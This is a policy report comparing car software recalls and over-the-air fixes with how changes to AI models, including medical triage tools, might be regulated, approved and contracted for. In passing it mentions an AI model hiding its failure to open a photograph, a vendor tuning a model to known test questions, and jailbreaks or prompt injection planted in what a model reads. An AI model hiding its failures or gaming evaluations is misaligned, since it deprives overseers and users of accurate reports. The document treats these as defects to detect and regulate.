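4. The maker repairs the cars free of charge. The law also lets it supply an identical or reasonably equivalent car, or refund the price less depreciation.
5. The maker tells NHTSA how many cars it has repaired, every quarter for two years and then once a year for three.

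Carmakers start most recalls without pressure from NHTSA, but the regulator influences many of the biggest. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), it influenced 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls in 2025. Those 102 covered 14.8 million vehicles, just over half of all vehicles recalled that year.

### Counting the repaired cars

NHTSA measures the success of a recall by its completion rate:

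```
completion rate = cars repaired / (cars recalled − cars exported, stolen, scrapped or unreachable)
```

Cars that a mechanic inspected and found to need no repair count as repaired. If a maker recalls 10,000 cars, of which 500 have been scrapped or exported, and repairs 6,500, its completion rate is 6,500 / 9,500, or 68%. NHTSA cannot verify the makers' counts, according to its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

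By the fifth quarter of reporting, the major makers had repaired 61% of the light vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022. About 80% of cars were repaired when the maker had a repair ready within 60 days, compared with roughly 50% when owners waited more than a year. The car's age matters even more than the wait. The repair rate is around 87% for cars up to three years old and falls after that because older cars change hands and their owners stop visiting the maker's dealers, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026).

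### A repair that needs no appointment

An over-the-air repair removes the trip to the dealer. *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites NHTSA officials who said these recalls had very high completion rates because owners have to do so little. Makers recalled 6.8 million vehicles with a full or partial over-the-air remedy in 2024 (23% of all vehicles recalled that year) and 4.4 million in 2025 (15%).

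NHTSA does not publish a separate completion rate for over-the-air recalls, but Tesla's figures allow a rough comparison. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives completion rates for 12 Tesla recalls after eight quarters. Tesla carried out the five largest over the air, while most of the seven smaller ones required a workshop visit.

| Recalls | Vehicles | Range of completion rates | Combined rate |
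|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest, over the air | 1,865,172 | 96.5% to 99.7% | about 99% |
| Seven smaller, mostly workshop | 21,287 | 69.4% to 88.7% | about 85% |

NHTSA warns against comparing recalls because parts shortages and the age of the cars affect the results. Comparing recalls by one maker with a fairly young fleet reduces this problem. It also means the workshop figure here is better than the industry average, so the usual benefit of an over-the-air repair is probably larger than 14 points. About 26,000 of the cars in the five large recalls still lacked the update after two years.

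US federal law does not require car owners to accept a recall repair, although dealers may not sell a new car with an open recall and rental companies may not rent one out. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, notes that makers send updates with the owner's permission, that some owners opt out, and that some cars are out of wireless range. Some other countries are stricter with owners. Germany can withdraw the registration of a car whose owner ignores a recall. Australia temporarily refused to register unrepaired cars with Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal at the occupants, and reached a completion rate of 99.9%. The maker's duty to offer the repair hardly differs between countries.

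### Can a maker fix a defect quietly?

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021), the investigation covered 765,000 cars and a dozen crashes, in which 17 people were injured and one died. In late September, without filing a recall, Tesla sent cars an update that improved their detection of emergency lights in the dark.

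On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla to ask about the update and reminded the company of the five-day rule. The letter's main point, quoted in The Drive's *Feds Order Tesla to Justify OTA Updates Instead of Recalling Cars*, was that a maker must file a recall notice whenever an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk.

There is a case for letting carmakers fix defects over the air without issuing a recall. The cars are already safer, the owners have nothing to do, and a company that must announce a defect every time it improves its software may improve it less often. But if the fix is not announced, people who crashed before the update would not learn that a known fault might have contributed. Owners who had declined the update would have no reason to change their minds, and nobody outside the company could check whether the fix worked.

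Whether an over-the-air update requires a recall depends on what the update is for. Adam Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, explains in *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* that a carmaker may improve an already safe car without issuing a recall. If the update corrects an unreasonable risk or a breach of a safety standard, the carmaker must file a recall, and it must send owners letters even if every car already has the fix. He suggests that carmakers treat doubtful cases as recalls.

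A recall can also remove something the maker added on purpose. In October 2020 Tesla gave some testers of its "Full Self-Driving" beta a "rolling stop" feature, which let the car pass a stop sign slowly without stopping. The feature had worked as designed for 15 months when, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided on a recall to disable it.

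### Updates that made cars more dangerous

Eleven days after NHTSA's letter, Tesla sent version 10.3 of the beta to its testers. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes what went wrong in unusual detail.

Tesla released the update late on Saturday 23 October. The car's computer has two chips, one of which sleeps in certain parked modes. When the car woke up, the chips could lose contact, which made the neural networks that process video run less consistently. The networks could then misjudge the speed of other vehicles, so the car might sound a collision warning or brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind.

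Complaints began on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla had cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it turned off the collision warning and automatic braking, returned the car to an earlier version, or did both. By that evening, engineers could reproduce the fault. They tested a corrected version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla decided on Tuesday to issue a recall and filed its report that Friday.

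Tesla's original report listed 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which already had the correction. In December, Tesla raised the total to 11,728 and reported that all of them had the correction by 12 November. It received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes or injuries. The damage was small partly because the release went only to a group of testers. If Tesla had sent it to every car at once, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty file in 2024, far more drivers would have encountered the fault before Sunday's complaints came in.

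The quick response also left some drivers with no automatic braking until the corrected version arrived. An AI provider that switches off a feature or tightens a filter in an emergency makes a similar trade-off.

The Jeep case went worse. WardsAuto reports that owners of the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an infotainment update on 10 October 2025, and that some of the cars then lost power and stranded their drivers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed by Jeep's maker, FCA US, covers 24,238 cars. The update could interrupt communication between the car's wireless module and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could then restart without warning while the car was moving.

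FCA US opened its investigation on 14 October. The same day, NHTSA called to say it had received over 200 complaints, and Canada's regulator reported seven more. The company had collected 111 customer assistance records and 69 field reports since 10 October, but it knew of no accidents or injuries. It declared a safety defect on 16 October.

By the time FCA US filed the recall, it had changed a setting on its servers to prevent further power losses, but it had no permanent repair. In its *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), the company told dealers to stop selling the affected cars and said it expected a repair by the end of the year. It wrote in a draft letter to owners that they would eventually need a dealer appointment, although the fault had reached their cars over the air. In February 2026, four months after the update, NHTSA still listed the recall as having no available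 remedy.

Tesla and FCA US differed greatly in their ability to undo an update. Tesla could return a car to its earlier software and had a tested correction within two days. FCA US used its servers to stop the immediate danger but could not quickly give owners a finished repair.

### When every car has the fix and the fault remains

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot led to a much larger recall in December 2023, covering 2,031,220 Teslas. The defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing the system, for example by not watching the road. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall. Its over-the-air update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and could suspend a driver who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

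In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation, which had found at least 13 fatal crashes where foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the December update was adequate, because it had learned of crashes in updated cars and its own first tests of such cars had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

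Crashes after the update do not prove that it failed, because no warning system stops every inattentive driver. A fair test would be whether updated cars crashed less often per mile driven with Autopilot on. But the inquiry does expose a weakness in the completion rate. The rate counts cars that received the software, so it could reach 100% even if the update did nothing to make drivers safer.

A blank camera screen is a well-defined fault and, unlike Autopilot, easy to test, but repairs for it have still failed. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, a trade site's account, describes Volvo's May 2025 recall of 413,151 cars for a rear-view camera fault. In December Volvo replaced the repair with a new one, which reset the completion rate from 93% to zero. The same account reports that Polestar needed three successive recalls for the camera in its Polestar 2. The third still had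 no remedy available in NHTSA's February 2026 list.

### Robotaxis, where the maker is also the owner

A robotaxi company runs its own fleet, so no private owner can postpone an update. NHTSA's annual report lists recalls of automated driving systems by Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox between 2022 and 2025. In these cases the company often files the recall after it has finished the repair.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 1,200 robotaxis that had been at risk of hitting gates, chains and similar barriers, though it had already updated the whole fleet by the end of 2024. Also in May 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles after one of them collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox paused its service, changed the software and then resumed.

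Recalls like these require nothing of passengers, and their completion rate is 100% from the start. They are mainly useful as a public record. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, or an insurer pricing the risk, can see which version had which fault and when the company corrected it.

A Waymo recall in December 2025 shows that a software fix can fail even when the company owns the fleet. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported that Waymo cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district reported more violations afterward. Waymo then recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry. The district's buses carried cameras, which gave it a record that Waymo did not control.

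### Approval before the update

The United States lets car makers certify their own vehicles and acts when something goes wrong. The European Union, Japan and many other countries use *type approval*, in which a public authority approves each type of car before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers what happens to that approval when the maker changes the software. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

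The regulation approves the maker's way of managing updates as well as the car. An authority audits the maker's process and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker then has to:

- record which software versions the car had before and will have afterwards
- check which cars the update suits, and whether it could disturb other systems
- decide whether it affects anything the authority approved, or adds a function the car did not have
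- tell the owner what the update changes
- make sure that if installation fails, the car returns to its previous version or goes into a safe state.

If an update affects an approved system, the maker must go back to the authority before releasing it. The maker can update other parts of the car without a new approval but must make the records available to the authority. The regulation also introduces an identification number for the software behind each approved function, such as steering. The number changes when an update alters that software in a way that matters for the approval, and an inspector can read it from the car.

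The check for disturbance to other systems is meant to prevent accidents like Jeep's, in which an infotainment update cut drive power. But the carmaker does the check itself, and a team that does not foresee a connection between two systems will record that there is none. Waiting for approval also delays changes that would make cars safer. Regulators of medical devices and high-risk AI similarly have to decide which changes can go ahead without their approval.

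### What would carry over to AI models

A recall law for AI models would need to define a defect. Car law is a useful starting point because it defines a defect by whether the risk is unreasonable, not by a list of forbidden faults. The Autopilot and rolling-stop recalls show that software can be defective even when it does exactly what its maker intended. By that standard, a model that reveals one customer's claim to another would be defective, and arguably a model that hides its failure to open a photograph would be too.

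Setting the threshold for a recall would be harder. Tesla recalled version 10.3 after 39 reports from fewer than 12,000 cars. A language model gives some wrong answers every day, and its successor will get different questions wrong, so a single failure cannot be enough to justify a recall. A regulator would have to set a maximum failure rate for each serious fault, and measuring rare failures takes thousands of test cases.

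The public record of car recalls would be easier to copy for AI models. Tesla's four-page filing on version 10.3 gives the software version, the number of cars, the first complaints and each step of the response. Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar accounts of their own faults, but they chose whether and when to do so. If AI companies had to file such reports by a short deadline, an insurer would have learned of a fault in its claims assistant while it could still recheck the affected claims. The requirement would also cover unannounced repairs, including those to the filters and routing software, which pinning does not freeze.

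Publishing security flaws within days could do harm, though. Nobody can use the Jeep report to stall someone else's car, but a description of a working jailbreak would help attackers against every version that still has the weakness. The early leak of the PHP flaws showed this danger. The provider could instead send the details to a regulator at once and publish them when the fix is in place.

The maker's duty to provide a remedy would change deployers' position most. A car maker has to repair the car the customer already owns, for up to 15 years, and cannot respond to a brake defect by recommending next year's model. A model provider does roughly that when it answers a flaw in an old snapshot by pointing to a newer one. A newer model that misreads the insurer's exclusion clauses is hard to call a reasonably equivalent replacement. Under such a duty, the provider would have to offer a filter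 or a narrowly retrained version of the old model. It might also retire models sooner, so the law would have to set how long the duty lasts.

Counting completed repairs makes little sense for a hosted model, since the provider can change its filters for all customers at once. An outsider should instead test whether the fix worked, as NHTSA did with updated Teslas. SecureBio similarly retested GPT-6.2 Astra after OpenAI had restored the model's refusals, but only because OpenAI gave it access. Fixes for downloaded models are hard to get to every user. States register cars, so a maker can find most owners, but nobody keeps a list of the people running a copy of Llama.

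Regulation 156 transfers less well because it depends on engineers being able to tell which functions an update affects. They usually can in a car, where steering and navigation are separate systems, although Jeep's engineers evidently missed a connection. New weights can change every answer a model gives, so providers would always have to answer that an update may affect the approved function. The regulation's identification number would transfer better. A provider could issue one number covering the weights, filters, default settings and routing rules, and change it whenever any of them changes. An insurer could then record the number with every claim and know when to test again.

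Car failures are also easier to notice than many AI errors, and no rule can change that. A driver whose Jeep stops on a motorway knows that something is wrong, and within four days NHTSA had more than 200 complaints. A customer whose claim the assistant wrongly rejects gets a plausible letter and may never question it. An AI regulator that waited for complaints would hear about outages and strange answers long before it heard about misread policies, so it would have to sample decisions itself or require deployers to do so.

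## When must a changed AI system be approved again?

Under UN Regulation 156, a carmaker can rewrite its navigation software freely but has to go back to the authority before changing approved steering. Regulators of medical AI also need to decide which changes require new approval, though a model doesn't divide into parts as neatly as a car does. They have worked on this problem since at least 2019. The European Union takes a similar approach in its rules for hiring tools, exam graders and other sensitive uses of AI, which take effect in December 2027.

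### Freeze the product or let it change?

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, described the choice a regulator faces once it has found a medical AI tool safe. The regulator can authorise only the version it examined, which they call a "locked" regime, or it can let the maker sell an "adaptive" tool that keeps changing.

Suppose a tool ranks emergency patients by urgency and often ranks women with heart attacks too low. If the regulator must review every change, hospitals have to keep using the faulty version until a second review ends, even though the maker may have a corrected one within weeks. If the regulator allows changes without review, hospitals get the correction at once, but they also get every later change, good or bad. After a year of updates, hospitals are no longer using the version tested in the trials that the regulator has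 on file.

Babic and colleagues think this argument over locking misses the main dangers, because a frozen tool can go wrong as conditions change. In *concept drift*, the link between symptoms and illness changes, as it did for a fever and cough in early 2020. In *covariate shift*, the patients change, for example when a tool tested in city hospitals moves to a town full of retired people. A model can also be unstable, giving two nearly identical patients very different scores. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to monitor tools continuously where they are used. They were not arguing for unrestricted updates, and Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes their warning that subtle updates, often unrecognised, can cause large and costly mistakes.

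Monitoring can't replace testing before an update, though. Detecting that a serious error has gone from one patient in 1,000 to two takes about 23,500 cases per version. An emergency department that sees 200 patients a day would need almost four months to collect them, and by then the new version would have made about 24 more serious errors than the old one would have.

In 2019, "adaptive" usually described a tool that kept learning from its own patients. In a product built on a hosted language model, the weights instead stay fixed until someone replaces them all at once. This makes the approved version easier to identify, but each change is larger, and the product's maker may not choose the date.

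### A plan for changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, looked for an approach between the two regimes. It published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

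Most AI medical devices in the United States go through a review called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After clearance, the maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its tool every few months would therefore need repeated reviews.

A *predetermined change control plan* avoids this. The maker submits the plan with the device, and FDA reviews both together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that it contain:

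- a description of the planned modifications, such as retraining the model on images from another make of scanner
- the methods for developing, validating and releasing each modification, including the tests it must pass
- an assessment of the effects of the modifications, covering their risks as well as their benefits.

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release each change in it without another submission. If a change falls outside the plan or fails its criteria, the maker needs a new submission before releasing it, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

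*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a tool that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated its model under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. The new model had to meet the same targets as the old one for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). No patient could appear in both the training data and the final test. The maker also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version in each subgroup, which guards against upgrades that improve average performance while harming some users.

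The plan limits what the maker can change. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the plan does not permit autonomous learning, new intended uses or "unrestricted model replacement".

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan.

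Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found only 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, of which 22 dated from 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 the first study found for 2024 alone. FDA's records may partly explain the discrepancy, since its public database disagreed with the individual device summaries for nine of the 34. In all the counts, most AI devices have no plan, though judging by the 2025 figure, plans seem to be becoming more common.

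It isn't clear why so few makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Lawyers quoted in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* (Eglovitch, 2025) warned companies not to underestimate how long a plan takes to write. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with very different amounts of experience had obtained one, and concluded that there must be barriers nobody has identified yet. Some makers may not expect to update their devices.

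The published plans also vary in quality. According to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. Among makers with a notification plan, 30% wrote to users directly and 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, which a nurse who has used a tool for a year is unlikely to reread.

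The radiology study found that the public summaries described neither continuous performance monitoring nor thresholds that would trigger retraining. The full, unpublished plans that FDA sees may include both. But the public evidence suggests that FDA has adopted advance approval of changes without the monitoring during use that Babic and colleagues thought mattered more.

### When the model belongs to someone else

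Fibresolve's maker retrained its own model on its own data at a time it chose. If the update had failed its tests, hospitals could have stayed on the old version. A maker that builds its device on a hosted general-purpose model has none of these advantages.

The maker may not be able to describe the planned change, because the successor may not exist when it writes the plan. Even the provider's recommended replacement can change during the notice period, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5. The maker also has no say over the training data, usually can't inspect them, and can't refuse the change. An FDA plan lets a maker release a modification that passes the plan's tests, but if no available successor passes, the provider still shuts off the old model on its retirement date.

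A maker could try to write a narrower plan that names two or three existing models as possible replacements, fixes the tests in advance, and requires each candidate to match the old model on every group of patients. Such a plan would resemble Fibresolve's, except that the maker would choose a model instead of training one. A plan that allowed any future model from the same provider would come close to unrestricted replacement, and FDA would have good reason to reject it.

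The other solution is to build the device on downloadable weights, which the maker can freeze and then update under its plan when it chooses. The maker then has to supply its own filters and repairs, but a medical device maker is responsible for its product's faults anyway.

### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone sells a high-risk AI system. The home insurer's claims assistant probably doesn't need one, since the Act's list of high-risk uses covers insurance only for pricing and risk assessment in life and health policies. Emergency triage and the screening of job applicants are on the list. The maker does the assessment itself for most listed uses, but an independent organisation called a *notified body* does it for medical devices above the lowest risk class.

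A *substantial modification* makes the system legally new, and Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines the term. A change is substantial if all of these are true:

1. Someone makes it after the system has gone on sale or into use.
2. The maker did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, or it changes the purpose for which the maker had the system assessed.

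Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. The exemption refers to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, and a fixed snapshot of a language model does not keep learning. A triage tool maker who wants to plan for a new base model would therefore rely on the second condition of the definition.

The Act doesn't specify how detailed the planning must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose project had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, notes that makers have a strategic choice. If they define the initial assessment broadly, they do more work at the start and face fewer reassessments later. But an overly broad definition would make the rule meaningless, because one sentence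 in the documentation saying that the maker may replace the model would "foresee" every replacement without showing that any was safe.

### Does swapping the base model count?

The definition of a substantial modification does not mention replacing the underlying model. CERRE discusses a vendor with a hiring tool that ranks applicants. The vendor replaces the tool's general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. In CERRE's view, whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the change.

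If the original assessment did not plan for the change, the answer depends on whether the change has "affected" the system's compliance. The AI Act's definition does not limit this to harmful effects. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, gives some support to a narrower reading, since its test is whether a change has created a different hazard or raised the level of risk. On that reading, a more accurate model would need no new assessment, but a better average score does not show that risk has stayed the same. In every upgrade that Xu and Wu studied, the new model did reliably worse on some test items, even when the average rose. A maker should therefore treat an unplanned swap as substantial unless its tests show that the tool still meets each requirement, for each group of people, as well as it did in the original assessment.

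Under the Blue Guide, a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification doesn't affect. This helps when a maker replaces the screen layout or adds a language, but less when it installs new weights, which can change every answer.

Changes to parts of a system other than the model's weights may also require new approval. CERRE suggests that the guidance should cover tools, system prompts, input and output filters, and human oversight as well as the model. Providers of hosted models can change filters without notice, so under that approach a change that the triage tool's maker never heard about could affect the tool's compliance.

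An approved change to one AI system can also cause faults in another. CERRE imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores each patient's risk before surgery, and its score influences how much anaesthetic the second suggests and how sensitive the third's ward alarms are. The alarm system's output feeds the fourth, which allocates beds. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a change plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the ward alarms may start missing patients even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Each vendor has followed the rules, and only testing the four systems together would reveal the fault.

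The European Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It was still preparing them in June 2026. The draft guidelines it published on 19 May cover the prior question of which systems are high-risk, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

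### An exemption for products that stay the same

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which left the definition of substantial modification unchanged. The new dates are:

| Systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
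| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A triage tool may belong in both rows. Under the amended Act, such a tool goes through the medical device procedure for its assessment. The Act has no rule for which date applies, so a careful maker would plan for the earlier one.

The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people well enough that some of the AI Act's duties need not apply. This could include medical devices.

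Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) treats such a change as equivalent to a substantial modification, and the Act's recitals support that reading. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

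The exemption gives makers a reason to avoid updates. A company that sells a hiring tool built on downloaded weights could leave it unchanged after December 2027 and stay outside the new requirements indefinitely. A competitor that uses a hosted model will have to replace that model within a year or two, and if the swap counts as a significant change, its tool will lose the exemption. The unchanged product could then face lighter rules than the updated one, even if the updated one is safer.

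### What a new frontier model triggers

The medical and high-risk rules apply to finished products. Other laws apply to the companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. These laws require a company to assess or describe a new model, but none of them requires the company to wait for approval.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report no later than the release of a new model of this size or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks and say whether outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report.

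SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their own way of deciding when a modification counts as substantial. An outsider can therefore check whether OpenAI or Anthropic followed its own rule, but each company chooses how demanding its rule is.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow the Californian law closely. From 1 January 2027, the act will require a similar report for new and substantially modified frontier models.

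The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most powerful models. Before putting such a model on the market, a company that signs the chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. Further training that makes the model more capable, new tools, or more computing power per answer could do so. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also update the report every six months, unless the model and its uses are unchanged or another exception applies.

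The code deals with small changes better than SB 53 because it is based on how a change affects risk. But both focus on disasters such as biological attacks. If a new snapshot handles chest pain differently, that difference alone would not trigger either of them. The triage tool's maker will find useful facts in these reports but still has to test the model on triage.

### A triage tool with 60 days left

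Suppose a company sells a tool that reads a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs and suggests an urgency level from 1 to 5. The tool uses a hosted model, has FDA clearance and a European certificate, and has been on sale since 2026. In January 2028 the model's provider gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model, the minimum notice that Anthropic currently promises.

The maker spends just two weeks choosing a successor and adapting its prompts, then three weeks testing. Testing can go that fast only if the maker has already saved enough labelled cases. If one patient in 20 belongs in the most urgent group, the maker needs about 8,700 records to get 435 such patients, which gives it a good chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% in the share classified correctly. The new model passes, and the maker has the results by day 35.

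How long approval takes depends on the route. The FDA aims to decide an ordinary 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time the maker spends answering questions. A Special 510(k), available for some changes to a maker's own device, usually takes about 30 days, but it requires well-established test methods, which language models may lack. In European Commission surveys, notified bodies have commonly reported 13 to 18 months for a new certificate. The table uses the fastest case for each route and assumes that the maker files on day 35.

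| Route | New model can go live | Time without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| US, swap covered by the change plan | Day 35 | None |
| US, Special 510(k) | Day 65 | 5 days |
| US, ordinary 510(k) | Day 125 | 65 days |
| EU, swap planned in the initial assessment and accepted by the notified body | Day 35 | None |
| EU, new assessment by a notified body | About day 430 | About a year |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a maker that needs only a change to an existing certificate. The fourth row may be too optimistic. Even if the AI Act exempts a planned swap, EU medical device law has its own controls on changes, which work through the notified body and the maker's quality system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that medical device law has no direct equivalent to the AI Act's "substantial modification". The maker would need the notified body to accept the same plan under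 both laws.

In the EU, the swap could also end the tool's exemption from the AI Act's new requirements, which it has because it was on sale before December 2027. If the replacement counts as a significant change, the maker has to meet all of those requirements for the first time, with less than two months before the old model is withdrawn.

The maker could get more time by running the old model on another platform. For example, the extra four months that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got on Amazon Bedrock would cover the wait for an ordinary 510(k), but only for a maker that already had access to the model there. The maker would also have to check the tool on the new platform.

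Starting earlier helps more. The provider publishes a model's earliest retirement date at release, so the maker could begin work on a successor four or five months before that date and have a 510(k) decision in time. Even the earliest start is not enough if approval takes as long as the model is available. A maker that chose Claude Opus 4.1 on its release day and waited 13 months for a European certificate would have received it a month after Anthropic retired the model.

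In the meantime, the hospital's nurses would have to rank patients without the tool. They can do that if they have kept in practice, so the hospital should schedule shifts without the tool beforehand.

A maker facing 65 days without a product also has a strong reason to decide that the new model changes nothing important. Under the 510(k) rules, the maker itself judges whether a change could significantly affect safety. If it decides the change could not, it records its reasoning in its own files and goes ahead, and FDA may not see that reasoning unless it later inspects the company.

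## Which rules and contracts already require new versions, or notice of them?

The triage tool's maker must satisfy regulators that slow down model changes. In 2026, two parts of the US government set terms for changes to the models they buy. The military wants each new model within a month of its release, while the agency that buys for much of the civilian government wants time to compare the new model with the old one.

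### The newest model within 30 days

The Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memo of 9 January. In it, the Secretary told the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with AI vendors that would let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Vendors' ability to meet that schedule is now "a primary procurement criterion" for models.

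The Secretary argues that military AI is a race, and that the department can't work with models that are months or years old because commercial models become "smarter and more robust every day". In the memo, the Secretary accepts that moving quickly carries risks, but argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memo lists test, evaluation and certification, along with contracting and hiring rules, as possible "blockers" to rapid use. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The department plans benchmarks for a model's "objectivity", but the memo sets no minimum test that a new version must pass before replacing the old one. It relies instead on giving operators new tools and collecting their feedback within days.

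The same 30-day target covers very different uses. One project, GenAI.mil, gives AI models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel. Another develops agents for battle management, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. User feedback is a reasonable way to find out that a new model writes worse summaries, but a poor way to find out that it misidentifies targets.

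Safety is one argument for upgrading quickly. GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks and prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and an army's enemies have good reason to plant hostile instructions in what its models read. Thirty days can be enough for a team that has its tests ready. SecureBio found in four days of early access that GPT-6.2 Astra had stopped refusing some dangerous biology requests. But Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and a unit starting without test cases would probably take as long.

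The target binds the AI office and, through purchasing, the vendors. It doesn't require any unit to give up a working version, and the department could keep an old model alongside the new one. Vendors pay to deliver each release to the military's networks, while the people who use the systems have to deal with any regression that a shortened test missed. The memo also requires program managers to buy systems with replaceable parts, so that a model can be changed without rebuilding everything around it.

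### Thirty days with both versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government buy from. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft contract clause it circulated in March, gave agencies four protections when a model changes:

- Before withdrawing or replacing a model, the contractor must make a "reasonable effort" to give the agency the old and new models side by side, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
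- Within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or affects truthfulness or performance, the contractor must report it.
- The contractor must give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing a company that supplies the AI.
- The agency can run its own tests on the system as its staff use it, at any time, and need not disclose them.

The last of these makes the others easier to enforce. An agency that reruns a fixed set of questions every week can detect an unannounced update itself, and a contractor that has never seen the questions can't tune the model to answer them well.

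The March draft covered all kinds of AI systems, and contractors had little time to respond. GSA extended the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GovWin also expected small businesses that build on commercial AI platforms to struggle with the notices because the platforms change often.

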